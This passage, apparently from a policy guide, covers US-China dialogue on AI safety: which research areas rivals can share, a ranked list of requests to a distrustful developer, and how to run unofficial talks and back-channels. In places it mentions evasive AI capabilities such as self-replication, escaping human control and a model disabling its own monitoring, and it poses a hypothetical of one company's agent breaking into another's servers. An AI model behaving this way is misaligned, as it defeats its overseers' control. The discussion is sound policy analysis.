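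Some AI safety practices resemble the early lock. A developer advised to keep someone on call who can halt a training run can do so without a foreign engineer's help. Measuring how much a model helps a trained biologist is closer to the later locks, because the result depends on small choices that the testers may never have written down. The comparison makes sharing AI safety techniques look easier than it is, because a technique that makes a model obey its developer often makes it a better product, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful.

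### What rivals could work on together

Bucknall and colleagues looked at technical AI safety research and asked how risky it would be for rival states to cooperate on each part of it. They used four criteria:

- whether the work would advance the most powerful AI capabilities worldwide
- whether it would improve the rival's capabilities relative to one's own
- whether it would expose other strategic secrets, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure
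- whether it would give a hostile participant a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software

They applied these to four areas where people had already begun or proposed to cooperate. The table lists their ratings, starting with the lowest risks.

| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
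|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Examples include a safety framework (a developer's own document setting out the model capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them) and a common definition of an AI incident, which Gong Ke also asked for at the Hong Kong forum. The risks are low because the drafters mostly write down what all sides already know. Each developer can then apply the text internally. But Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that states and companies use standard-setting to advance their own interests,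 and a distrustful developer will also be aware of this.

Verification here means checking a claim that someone has already made, such as how much computing power a training run used. The parties can agree beforehand on what the check will reveal. The paper's analogy is the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed countries to fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector in a data centre might still notice how the owner protects it. A rival that helps build a checking tool could also hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to fake compliance. Developing the tool in public and paying people to find its flaws would reduce that danger. The favourable rating covers joint research on such methods, but not inspections by a rival.

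Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. Testers checking whether a model is dangerous try to bring out its best performance, and the techniques they use can also improve its ordinary work. Tests of biological or cyber capabilities may also require specialist knowledge that governments keep secret. Infrastructure is shared research equipment, from testing software to a jointly owned computing cluster. Sharing testing software like that published by Britain's AI Security Institute reveals little. A cluster is riskier because a participant could use it to train something harmful, although its partners would be more likely to notice this on a shared cluster than on a private one.

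Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are less challenging than the other two areas. They do not rank all four or tell rivals to avoid the harder two. They also did not assess benefits, so a subject could be given four "minimal" ratings and still hardly improve safety. The ratings are based on the judgement of a large group of researchers, not on experiments, and mainly concern states. A company also has commercial secrets to lose, so its ratings would probably be higher.

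Two other teams have proposed subjects for US-China talks. In *Topics for track IIs*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for useful subjects that carried little risk of leaking sensitive information. They worried that talks could spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or accidentally disclose how capable a country's or company's systems already are.

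Their list has seven themes. Three concern governance by developers, by national governments and between countries. The other four cover how to prevent dangerous AI from spreading to third countries, how AI could cause a catastrophe, technical safety methods, and safety evaluations. Participants can discuss most of these using published material. On governance by developers, for example, they could compare what each company learned when it introduced outside red-teaming or restricted a model after release.

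The Oxford study *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* started from what the United States and China already agree on. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 44 policy and company documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They extracted 430 passages, sorted them by risk and governance approach, and rated the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak.

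| Overlap | Risks | Approaches to governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users lack information about a system; systems are unreliable | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested parties together |
| Moderate | Poor robustness, bias, models nobody can explain, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarks, evaluations, adversarial testing |
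| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure of information, limits on data or computing power, liability, pilot schemes |

Siddiqui and colleagues then assigned subjects to channels. They would have governments discuss tests for capabilities that threaten national security, and how to keep advanced AI away from non-state groups. Standards bodies would handle reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, as matters of commercial product safety. Companies would work on labels that show where content came from. Unofficial dialogues would cover newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain amount of computing power, or using AI to test AI.

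The lists differ most on dangerous capabilities. Guest and Williams separate offensive ones, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon, from evasive ones, such as a model's ability to copy itself to a server its developer does not control. They would share technical details only about tests for evasive capabilities, because they think a rival could hardly use a model's escape as a weapon against someone else. In the Oxford documents, however, Chinese and American texts overlapped quite strongly on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, but the Chinese texts mentioned self-replication and escape from human control much less. An outside party that wants to avoid leaks would therefore pick the subject its counterpart was less worried about. Chan's account of Chinese opinion in 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, suggests that this gap in concern has narrowed.

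Even in the biological overlap, the approaches differ. A Chinese state think tank tested models for hazardous chemicals as a category of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The American documents focused on how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could find on the internet. Two teams could therefore agree to "test for chemical risk" and then run quite different tests.

Risk assessments show the opposite mismatch. Guest and Williams consider them a low-risk subject, and Bucknall and colleagues think shared safety frameworks suit rivals, but the Oxford team found weak overlap on risk assessments and on disclosure. Talks about risk assessments would be safe but might make no progress until both sides agreed on what an assessment is for. The two sides also differ on outside audits. The American companies had promised independent testing, while an Alibaba white paper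 presented a neutral third party as an option for companies that cannot do the work themselves. A Chinese developer may therefore think a request for an audit questions its competence.

RAND would avoid technical cooperation, but Bucknall and colleagues favour technical research on verification, and Guest and Williams accept some technical safety methods. The difference depends partly on how well participants can recognise a harmless technique, which takes practice.

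All three lists have aged. The Oxford team relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which has since been rescinded, and used release papers from only three American developers. According to the university's summary of the study, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), the team excluded subjects that either country would find too sensitive, so the results partly reflect that choice. The lists are also not independent of each other. Saad Siddiqui was a lead contributor to both the Oxford study and the Bucknall paper, and Guest and Williams thank him for his comments. The Oxford team also concede that common ground does not show which subjects are most worth discussing.

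### Leaks, and the limits of choosing safe subjects

A sceptic can object that sharing safety knowledge strengthens a rival, because that knowledge also makes AI systems more capable. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it towards the ones they prefer. Developers introduced it partly to make models follow instructions safely, but it also made them much more useful. Guest and Williams point out that research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) seems to have helped other researchers build models that handle longer texts.

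Safety knowledge can also reveal weaknesses. A detailed account of how a company protects its model weights would help a thief. If a country admits that the AI in its critical infrastructure fails under unusual conditions, a rival learns where to attack.

Guest and Williams reply that participants can leave out unpublished technical details, unpublished facts about what anyone's models can do, and anything that would help a person get around a defence. They also name technical fields in which progress adds little to a model's usefulness. One is multi-agent safety, which tries to prevent harm when many AI systems interact, as simple trading programs did in the 2010 "flash crash". Another is anomaly detection, which raises an alarm when a system behaves oddly. A third is power aversion, which aims to stop a system from seeking money or influence that its task does not need, and could well make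 the system less capable.

The filter would stop many of the worst leaks, and it has little downside when a subject is already public. But it fails in several ways, some of which Guest and Williams acknowledge.

A participant can reveal information through its choice of topics. If a company says it has begun red-teaming for cyberattacks, listeners may conclude that its models have become good at them. If its staff keep returning to biological weapons, listeners may suspect that the staff have seen something alarming in an unreleased model. Silence can reveal just as much when listeners know the company used to discuss the subject freely. A convenor can reduce this problem by setting the agenda from published documents and giving each danger equal time.

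A harmless detail can also become valuable later. Testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks. Bucknall and colleagues observe that some developers now build this instruction into their reasoning models. Anyone who had classed it as a testing method in 2022 would have judged it safe to share and given away something useful. Sharing tests of evasive capabilities carries the same risk. METR, an American organisation that evaluates models, studied whether AI systems could copy themselves and survive without help. That work could help anyone build a more independent AI agent, for whatever purpose.

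The two sides may disagree about what counts as misuse. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents can also block questions about politics, and China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". An American company that shares a better way to recognise forbidden requests may therefore be helping to improve censorship. An expert on capabilities would not catch this risk, because the shared method does not make the model more powerful.

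Strict filtering also removes much of the value, because developers learn most about new dangers from models they have not released, and the filter excludes those observations. A participant who believes that openness builds trust may break the rule on purpose. The choice of subject also does not protect against a tampered-with phone or a new acquaintance who writes a month later. Guest and Williams leave these risks out of their analysis, so the rules of the meeting have to address them.

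Guest and Williams doubt that accidental disclosure always makes matters worse. A developer that overestimates its rival may race harder than it needs to, and a leak could correct the mistake. Formal models of such races give conflicting answers, so nobody should leak on purpose to calm a rival. The direct losses from disclosure are a better guide to what a company with secrets can safely share.

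### Five requests in order

A worked example shows how the three considerations combine. A hypothetical developer trails the leading companies, works in a country whose government is at odds with those companies' governments, and fears its secrets will leak. It also suspects that foreigners talk about safety to slow it down. A university group abroad is considering five requests and scores each from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scores are illustrative rather than taken from the studies above, and another group could defend different ones.

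| Order | Request | Safety gained | Secrets given away | Safety minus secrets | Trust needed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name an incident contact | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Publish a safety framework | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Share a test method | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | Share dangerous-capability results | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | Admit outside evaluators | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The group treats trust differently from the other two scores because a developer can accept a loss of secrets in return for more safety, but won't start an exchange if it doesn't trust the other side enough. The group therefore orders its requests by the trust they need, and uses the "safety minus secrets" column to decide whether each one is worth making.

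An incident contact is the first thing to ask for because the developer has to share only a name and a secure address. The developer could also receive warnings about attacks through that contact. A safety framework reveals little if it leaves out unpublished details, but sharing one takes slightly more trust because critics can quote it against the developer.

The third request should be about a test for evasive behaviour, such as one that checks whether a model tries to switch off its own monitoring. The group could offer its own method first and ask the developer only for comments. The developer would then reveal less, and both sides would find out whether their engineers can work together.

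The fourth request has a net score of zero, so the group should change it before asking. Full results would show how the developer tests and how strong its model is. If the developer reports only whether a model crossed an agreed threshold, the safety score might fall to 3 and the secrets score to 2, for a net score of 1. Even this answer reveals roughly what the model can do, so the secrets score shouldn't fall to 1.

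Outside evaluators would add the most safety, because they would not have to take the developer's word for its results. They would also see the most, especially if they were embedded in the company. Few distrustful developers would agree to such access at the start.

The order of the requests depends on how much weight each side gives each column. If the developer counts secrets twice, the net scores from top to bottom become 1, 1, −1, −4 and −3, and only the first two requests are still worth making. If the university group counts safety twice, the scores become 5, 5, 4, 4 and 6, and outside evaluators move to the top. A group focused mainly on safety is therefore tempted to open with the request this developer is least likely to accept.

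The scores in the table would differ for another developer. For one that fears lawsuits more than spies, the trust score for a published framework might rise from 2 to 4, because a regulator could hold the developer to loose wording, as Meta feared when it refused the European code. A shared test method would then become the second request. The safety scores can change as well. Bucknall and colleagues cite safety commitments that a Chinese state think tank released in 2024 and 17 companies signed. If the hypothetical developer had signed them and was already drafting a framework, a foreign request to publish one would add perhaps 1 point of safety instead of 3, and the group would do better to ask for something else.

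## Setting up and running an unofficial dialogue

A developer that would ignore a foreign group's letter may still send someone to a private meeting. A distrustful developer will look closely at who is issuing the invitations, who is paying for the rooms and who may know that the meeting took place before it replies.

The best-known meetings of this sort took place in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, brought together scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere with representatives of Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024, in an article that TodayHeadline republished as *US companies and Chinese experts engaged in secret diplomacy on AI safety*. The three companies declined to comment. Apart from a short statement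 by the Shaikh Group's chief executive, the public account comes from people who spoke anonymously to that one newspaper.

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), the most detailed practical guide, came out in the same month as the second meeting. Guest, Aird and Heide advised people who organise talks between experts from American and Chinese institutions. They drew on three past cases, on mediators' handbooks, which deal mostly with violent conflict, and on their own experience, which they call limited. Their main case is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain discussed nuclear arms control from 1957. None of this evidence compares dialogues that followed the advice with dialogues that did not, so an organiser should treat the advice as practitioners' know-how.

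### Choosing a convenor

The convenor invites the participants, sets the rules and hosts the talks. Developers will ask who is paying it. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism. Other critics thought Pugwash was too anti-communist, and both groups avoided its ideas. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend money from foundations that have no strong link to a political party or to a hard or soft line on the other country. A convenor would find it difficult to explain to a Chinese developer why its funder also pays for campaigns to restrict chip exports.

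The Shaikh Group usually mediates in regions of conflict, particularly the Middle East, so it was neither a rival of the companies nor a regulator. Institutions from each country can also hold a dialogue together. Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua have run one on AI and national security for seven years, according to the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). An outside group can also visit a developer. Maxwell reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (2026) that a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, went to OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026 and briefed technical staff.

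| Convenor | Suits a developer that | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Private mediator | Distrusts governments and rivals alike | May miss a technical misunderstanding |
| Paired institutions, one from each country | Wants a host it already knows | Each host may lean towards its own government |
| Institute in a third country | Fears giving the other side a home advantage | Its funders and its country's alliances still matter |
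| Visiting safety group | Will talk in its own office but not at a conference | No rival is there to make a matching offer |

Guest and colleagues suggest holding the dialogue in Switzerland or Singapore, which have fairly good relations with both countries. They advise checking visas early, since some scientists missed Pugwash meetings because they lacked visas. They also recommend leaving time for meals and excursions, where people get to know each other.

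### Telling governments

The convenor can keep the talks secret from governments, inform them without asking for anything, or invite serving officials to attend in a private capacity. The convenor of the Geneva talks seems to have informed them, since a negotiator told the Financial Times that the White House and British and Chinese officials knew of the meetings.

Organisers probably cannot keep a dialogue secret from governments. Guest and colleagues think they could not hide the participants' identities from governments and should not want to, because officials who find out later may suspect private citizens of conducting foreign policy. Chinese participants will tend to have closer links with their government than Americans do with theirs, as Soviet scientists did at Pugwash. If the organisers tell neither government, the Chinese government may learn of the talks while the US government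 does not, and the American participants will have to explain why.

It is hard to know which government offices to tell about a dialogue. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies that could contribute on advanced AI, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency. None is clearly responsible for testing models or for diplomacy about their risks, and responsibility in China is also scattered. A friendly official in one department therefore cannot protect a participant from an angry official in another. The organisers can send the same short note to several offices in each country and show it to every participant, so that a company worried about foreign spies knows what the organisers have told the foreign government.

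Governments have reasons to tolerate such talks. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, said on the podcast that governments have "total deniability" about what comes out of it. They can adopt an idea or walk away from it. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, recalled in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that after Beijing cut off military talks in 2022, American officials used unofficial dialogues to float ideas for restarting them, then took the ideas back to formal negotiations.

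### Finding people who can speak for the developer

A useful participant understands the technology and can reach whoever decides when a model is released. Few people can do both. An engineer may know how to run a test but have no say over the release date, and a policy chief who can influence the chief executive may not know whether the test takes six days or six weeks. Inviting one of each is safer. Guest and colleagues favor mostly technical participants, because technical questions more often have right answers that rivals can look for together.

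Organizers also look for people who follow the rules of a meeting, understand how hard the problem is and will consider ideas beyond their side's official position. Each participant should say how much influence they have in their own organization. Otherwise, when a company does the opposite of what its researcher argued for, the other side may conclude that the researcher lied.

The Geneva meetings show how much depends on the guest list.

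| Party | Part in the Geneva meetings | What it could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere | Sent scientists and policy experts | Compare practices and take ideas to their own managers |
| Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions | Sent representatives | Explain Chinese research and official thinking; advise ministries and companies |
| Google DeepMind | Received a briefing but did not attend | Learn what the others discussed |
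| ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu | Did not take part | Nothing directly |
| American, British and Chinese governments | Knew of the talks | Adopt ideas or ignore them |

This group could agree on terms, compare research priorities and draft proposals for other forums. It could also tell Chinese government advisers, fairly directly, what worried three Western developers. It could not arrange for Chinese and American companies to run the same test before a release, because none of the Chinese companies the newspaper named had anyone there who could commit to it.

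A professor's assurance is weaker evidence than a company employee's. Suppose an American developer sees a 50% chance that a Chinese rival will run a costly test, and a professor tells it that the rival takes testing seriously. If the professor would say this 90% of the time when the rival was going to test and 70% of the time when it was not, the American developer should raise its estimate only to about 56%. That is below the two-thirds needed for testing to make sense in the earlier example of two developers. The rival's own head of safety might be equally likely to give a true assurance but give a false one only 30% of the time, for fear of facing the same people at the next meeting. That person's assurance would raise the estimate to 75%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why it is worth considerable effort to get a company employee to take part.

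One person at the talks told the Financial Times that agreement among this set of actors would make it much easier to bring the others along. That may have been more plausible than it sounds, because in 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the central and city governments fund, was one of China's leading developers, according to Guest and colleagues. The newspaper did not name the other state-backed institutions in Geneva, so one of them may have trained advanced models itself. Even if one had, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu would have had to follow an understanding they had not helped write.

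Google DeepMind was absent from the Western side. The briefing let it learn about the talks at little risk, but the three companies that attended could learn little about it in return. If they had agreed to delay releases for testing, each would still have had to worry that Google would not delay its own.

An industry body could in principle speak for the missing companies. Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety & Development Association in early 2025, during the AI summit in France. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* describes it as dealing with foreigners while its authority at home remains unclear. An organiser who invites such an association should ask which developers have authorised it to speak for them, and on which topics.

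Experts from other countries can make a US-China meeting feel less like a contest between two sides, but they can also tilt it toward the United States. Of the ten countries that produced the most AI research by a 2022 count, seven were clearly American allies, and the other three were the United States, China and India. Organisers also have to choose between new participants, who bring more people into the dialogue, and returning ones, who already know the rules and each other.

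### Agreeing what may leave the room

Most unofficial dialogues use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. People can then think aloud without being named in the press, and a good idea does not become suspect because of who proposed it. Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology who joined several dialogues in China in the summer of 2026, told NPR that people speak more candidly in such meetings and feel no need to reach a public consensus.

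The rule protects people less in a small group. If only one Canadian developer is present, attributing a remark to "a Canadian developer" identifies the speaker. For sensitive sessions, the organisers may need a stricter rule, under which participants repeat nothing outside the room without the speaker's consent.

Organizers must also decide whether to publish the list of participants. Keeping it private lowers the political risk of attending and stops one controversial participant from harming the others' reputations. But participants may want public credit for working on safety, and readers take a statement more seriously if they know who is behind it. Guest and colleagues suggest naming the participants who benefit from publicity and saying that others also attended.

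A rule about quotations does not stop theft or careless talk, so an organiser can also ask everyone to leave phones outside, have one person keep the only notes, and tell participants to inform their company's security staff of any later approach by a new acquaintance. The group also needs an agreed sentence for any journalist who calls. Americans in a long-running dialogue on military AI gave interviews before a meeting in Thailand in May 2024, but asked the reporter to hold the story until the meeting ended to "protect the process", according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*.

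### Setting the agenda and running the discussion

The two sides came to the official US-China talks in Geneva in May 2024 with different agendas. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, called the talks "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation. The organiser of an unofficial dialogue can avoid some of this by getting both sides to confirm the questions in writing before anyone books travel.

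*The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), a column in The Korea Times, argued that safety talks should stay separate from the rest of the economic contest and aim only to show each side what the other fears. That is sensible for governments, which can discuss chips elsewhere, but a Chinese engineer may have no other place to raise them and may keep returning to the subject if the chair forbids it. The organisers could set aside a fixed hour for the grievance, record it, and then ask the group to return to the test or incident it came to discuss.

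Practical cases work better than general principles. The group that met in Thailand found early on that its Chinese members preferred broad principles, so the Americans introduced role-play. In one exercise, a weapon from "Green-Land" killed a pilot from "Blue-Land" because an algorithm failed. The participants soon saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless Green-Land had done a great deal beforehand to make its testing of the weapon visible. In a version for AI developers, one company's agent might break into another company's servers during an evaluation. The two teams would then work out whom to call and what evidence would persuade the victim that nobody had ordered the attack.

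Guest and colleagues describe several ways a facilitator can help, drawn from the track-two practitioner Peter Jones. The facilitator can supply facts the group lacks, such as a recent finding about how models behave, or point out that two people are using a word differently. The facilitator can also comment on the discussion itself. In one of Jones's dialogues, each side thought its own politics messy and the other side's orderly, so each waited for the other to move first. The deadlock broke once Jones pointed this out. When a whole group is stuck, a few people with the same job may make more progress by meeting separately. Jones suggests that Indian and Pakistani submariners, for example, might agree where their delegations could not.

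### Interpreting well

Even when an interpreter translates every word correctly, the two sides can have different ideas of what they agreed. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general in the Thailand group, recalled that his side would say "system" where the Chinese side used a term that was translated as "platform". The two sides also had different ideas of which weapons counted as autonomous, and noticed only when they wrote their definitions down.

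Many terms in AI safety have more than one meaning. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, pointed out that when Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI in July 2026, he could have meant protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats. "Align" is also ambiguous. A negotiator said the follow-up planned after the Geneva meetings would cover how to align AI with the legal codes, norms and values of each society. Western researchers often use "alignment" to mean making a model do what its developers intend, but for a Chinese company, aligning a model with the law includes keeping it within political limits.

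Guest and colleagues recommend interpreters who know machine learning and a glossary that experts from both sides write together. Limiting the dialogue to fluent English speakers would save time but exclude some of the best people. The glossary should also include examples. If both sides agree to "test before release", each should describe a case that would break the promise. If only one side counts a limited trial with business customers as a release, the examples will reveal that difference before it causes a problem.

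### Publishing, and taking the results home

Organisers should settle whether to publish anything before the first session, since people speak differently when they expect a statement. They have several options.

| What they publish | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody has to defend a common position | If the meeting leaks, others will describe it first |
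| A chair's summary | Participants need not bargain over wording | Any of them can disown it |
| An agreed text without names | Outsiders learn that both sides share a concern | Readers cannot judge who stands behind it |
| An agreed text with names | Participants lend it their reputations | Drafting takes up the meeting, and some people will stay away |

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy released a chair's summary, *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026), about five weeks after the meeting in Vienna. Participants can be named and still talk frankly. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) gives common recommendations and lists the members of both delegations, although the discussions in Beijing were off the record.

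A statement can partly reassure each side by showing its engineers that the other side is worried too. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists drew up safety guidelines for combining genetic material from different organisms, and the US National Institutes of Health adopted recommendations from their published summary. But nearly all of those scientists came from the United States or its allies, so Asilomar is weak evidence on whether a statement can persuade rivals.

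Guest and colleagues expect most of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own organisations. The American members of the Thailand group planned for this by meeting Pentagon officials before they left and scheduling another meeting for their return. Within a week of a meeting, a company participant could write a one-page memo setting out what the other side offered, what decision the company needs to make in response, and who there can make it. The next meeting should open with the answers, even if they are all no. Hass said that over seven years of the Brookings dialogue, some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and then productivity rose in steps, so an organiser should not give up after one unproductive meeting.

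### Sending a single message through a back-channel

In a dialogue, perhaps twenty people explore a subject over months. A back-channel suits a single warning or offer that either side would have to reject in public, such as "one of your agents is inside our network, and we will say nothing for two days if you help us remove it".

The sender first needs a go-between whose calls the other chief executive will take. The message should be short enough to memorise and should say when the offer expires. The sender tells the go-between which questions they may answer and which they must bring back, and has them repeat the message aloud. The recipient should repeat it too. If the recipient doubts that the go-between speaks for the sender, they can ask for a small sign, such as a harmless phrase in the sender's next public speech.

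If an offer made through a go-between leaks, each side can say that the go-between was acting alone. Governments also value this deniability. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes private talks about limits on AI that President Trump was rejecting in public.

Deniability also makes a broken promise hard to prove. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet ambassador brought Robert Kennedy a letter that put the understanding about the missiles in Turkey in writing. Kennedy handed it back, leaving the Soviet side with only his word. Two companies would be in a similar position if they disagreed about what the go-between had said, or if one of them replaced its chief executive. They can reduce the risk by each keeping an identical unsigned text, though it could leak or turn up in a lawsuit. They also need a competition lawyer's advice before either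 offers to delay a release.

Setting up a channel also does not oblige either side to respond. In 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a line the two governments had set up for crises. The Chinese military did not connect the call, Kimmel notes. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, suggests in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing might respond to a serious AI incident as it did to Covid-19, by shutting outsiders out.

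The incident channel that the American and Chinese governments announced in September 2026 is meant to depend less on personal ties. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two would then need a common threshold for passing on reports and technical staff to handle them. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* names the lack of private-sector involvement as a weakness, and companies will often be the first to notice that something has gone wrong. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments should get into the habit of talking before they need to. Companies can do the same by regularly sending routine messages, so that an urgent one comes from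 someone the recipient already knows.

### How dialogues go wrong

Some participants turn out to have no standing with the developer. If asked when their company would decide something, they describe national policy, or promise to check and never report back. An organiser can easily find this out by asking each person to get an answer from their company to one small question before the next meeting.

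Some participants only recite prepared positions. After the official US-China talks in May 2024, the American side said it had raised China's "misuse of AI", and Beijing said it had rebuked Washington for its "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). If the opening remarks at an unofficial meeting sound like press releases, the organisers should cut the speeches and move to smaller groups or a role-play. Participants sometimes stick to prepared positions out of fear rather than obstinacy. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

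A party may also join for publicity or to gain time. Kimmel warns that governments on both sides may want talks that lead nowhere, because the talks give them something to put in a summit document, make them look responsible or delay binding rules. A company could use its attendance in the same way while it lobbies against a law. Such a company will typically be eager for a photograph and a joint statement but vague about what work it will do, so the organisers should hold back any publicity until the work has been done.

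Intelligence gathering is harder to prevent because some participants regard it as the purpose. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials defend official talks as a way for Washington to learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese company that reads this has good reason to be careful. One American in the Thailand group assumed that somebody at every meeting was there to collect information about the American side. He didn't mind, because a spy's report would get his arguments to the Chinese government faster. That attitude works for someone who wants to reach the government, but not for an engineer who knows how an unreleased model works. If someone asks about staff, hardware or future models when the agenda doesn't require it, that is a reason to stop the session.

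Governments can also take control of a dialogue through its participants. A ministry may replace someone at the last moment, or a whole delegation may drop a subject in the same week its government does. The risk exists on the American side as well as the Chinese, since the American former officials in the Thailand group also briefed their old colleagues. A convenor can insist on choosing each participant by name and hold some sessions for company staff alone, but it still needs some official goodwill. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in an economic dialogue for a Washington think tank, told NPR that such talks need some government support on both sides. Some participants found the Trump administration less engaged than its predecessors.

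People who regularly attend unofficial dialogues may come to expect too much of them. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people from unofficial dialogues or AI safety work to rate twelve topics for government talks. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress, while the other group was more hopeful about nearly all twelve. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and mostly made up of his own contacts, and the former officials may have been less hopeful because they were tired. Still, a dialogue would benefit from including someone who has negotiated unsuccessfully with the other side.

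Contact that runs entirely through one intermediary ends when that intermediary loses its funding or one side's trust. The intermediary may also soften messages to keep the talks going. If participants still cannot reach each other directly after several meetings, or know the other side's views only from the intermediary, the organisers should share participants' contact details with each other and bring in a second host.

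The press may find out anyway. The Financial Times wrote that the Geneva meetings took place with the "knowledge" of three governments. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* turned this into a briefing of officials before the meetings, and Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024) said the talks "received support" from those governments. Cohen (2024), in *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*, called Tsinghua "CCP-backed" (backed by the Chinese Communist Party). The participants had said nothing in public, so they had no account of their own to point to.

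The exposure did not end the White House's interest in the subject. Later that month, Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, called AI safety "a good place for collaboration" in a Financial Times article that Today in the Markets reposted. It is unknown whether the exposure harmed the people who had attended.

### Secrecy and the public's right to know

The case for secrecy is that without it some people would stay away and others would say less. Contact with a rival country can damage a career or a cause. President Johnson's administration kept away from Pugwash for fear that opponents would accuse it of associating with communist stooges. An engineer at a Chinese developer may run a greater risk than an American professor, and a developer that already suspects a trap has little reason to take part publicly.

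However, AI companies have a lot of money at stake in how governments regulate them. A Carnegie Endowment publication (2026) recommends that governments use developers' expertise while bearing in mind the companies' own interests. Nobody can do that without knowing that a company was involved. Policy proposals discussed in Geneva fed into discussions around a UN Security Council meeting and Britain's AI summit months before the public learned of the talks, so smaller developers and campaign groups had no chance to object. Paul Berg, who organised Asilomar, invited journalists so that its conclusions would not look like the work of "a secretive meeting of scientists".

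Guest and colleagues accept that confidentiality can seriously harm accountability, but think it is worthwhile for unofficial talks among technical experts. Their argument is strongest for hiding who said what, which makes it easier for people to change their minds and does the public little harm. It is much weaker for hiding that a meeting took place, especially once its proposals reach a public body. A reasonable compromise is to announce the convenor, the funders, the subject and the kinds of organisation present soon after each meeting, and to name individuals who agree to it. Any proposal that goes to a government should include a note of its origin. A back-channel warning about an attack in progress can't be disclosed that quickly, but the companies could agree in advance to disclose the exchange once the danger has passed.

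## What unofficial dialogues have achieved

Between 2022 and May 2024, China and Western countries held eight unofficial or track 1.5 dialogues on AI, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Two of them dealt mainly with the safety of the most advanced models. Participants usually think such meetings are worthwhile, but they can value a meeting that doesn't change how any developer tests its models.

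Dialogues can have four kinds of result. The most modest is that each side learns what the other fears and how it makes decisions. A stronger result is that both sides accept the same definition or list of dangers. The third is an official agreement, which commits governments, at least in public. For an outside party that wants safer models, the strongest result is that a developer changes what it does.

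| Result | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| Better understanding | Participants predict the other side's decisions better than colleagues who stayed at home |
| Shared wording | Both sides sign a text, and people who did not attend start to use its terms |
| Official agreement | Governments agree, and notes or officials' accounts show the idea passing from the dialogue to the negotiators |
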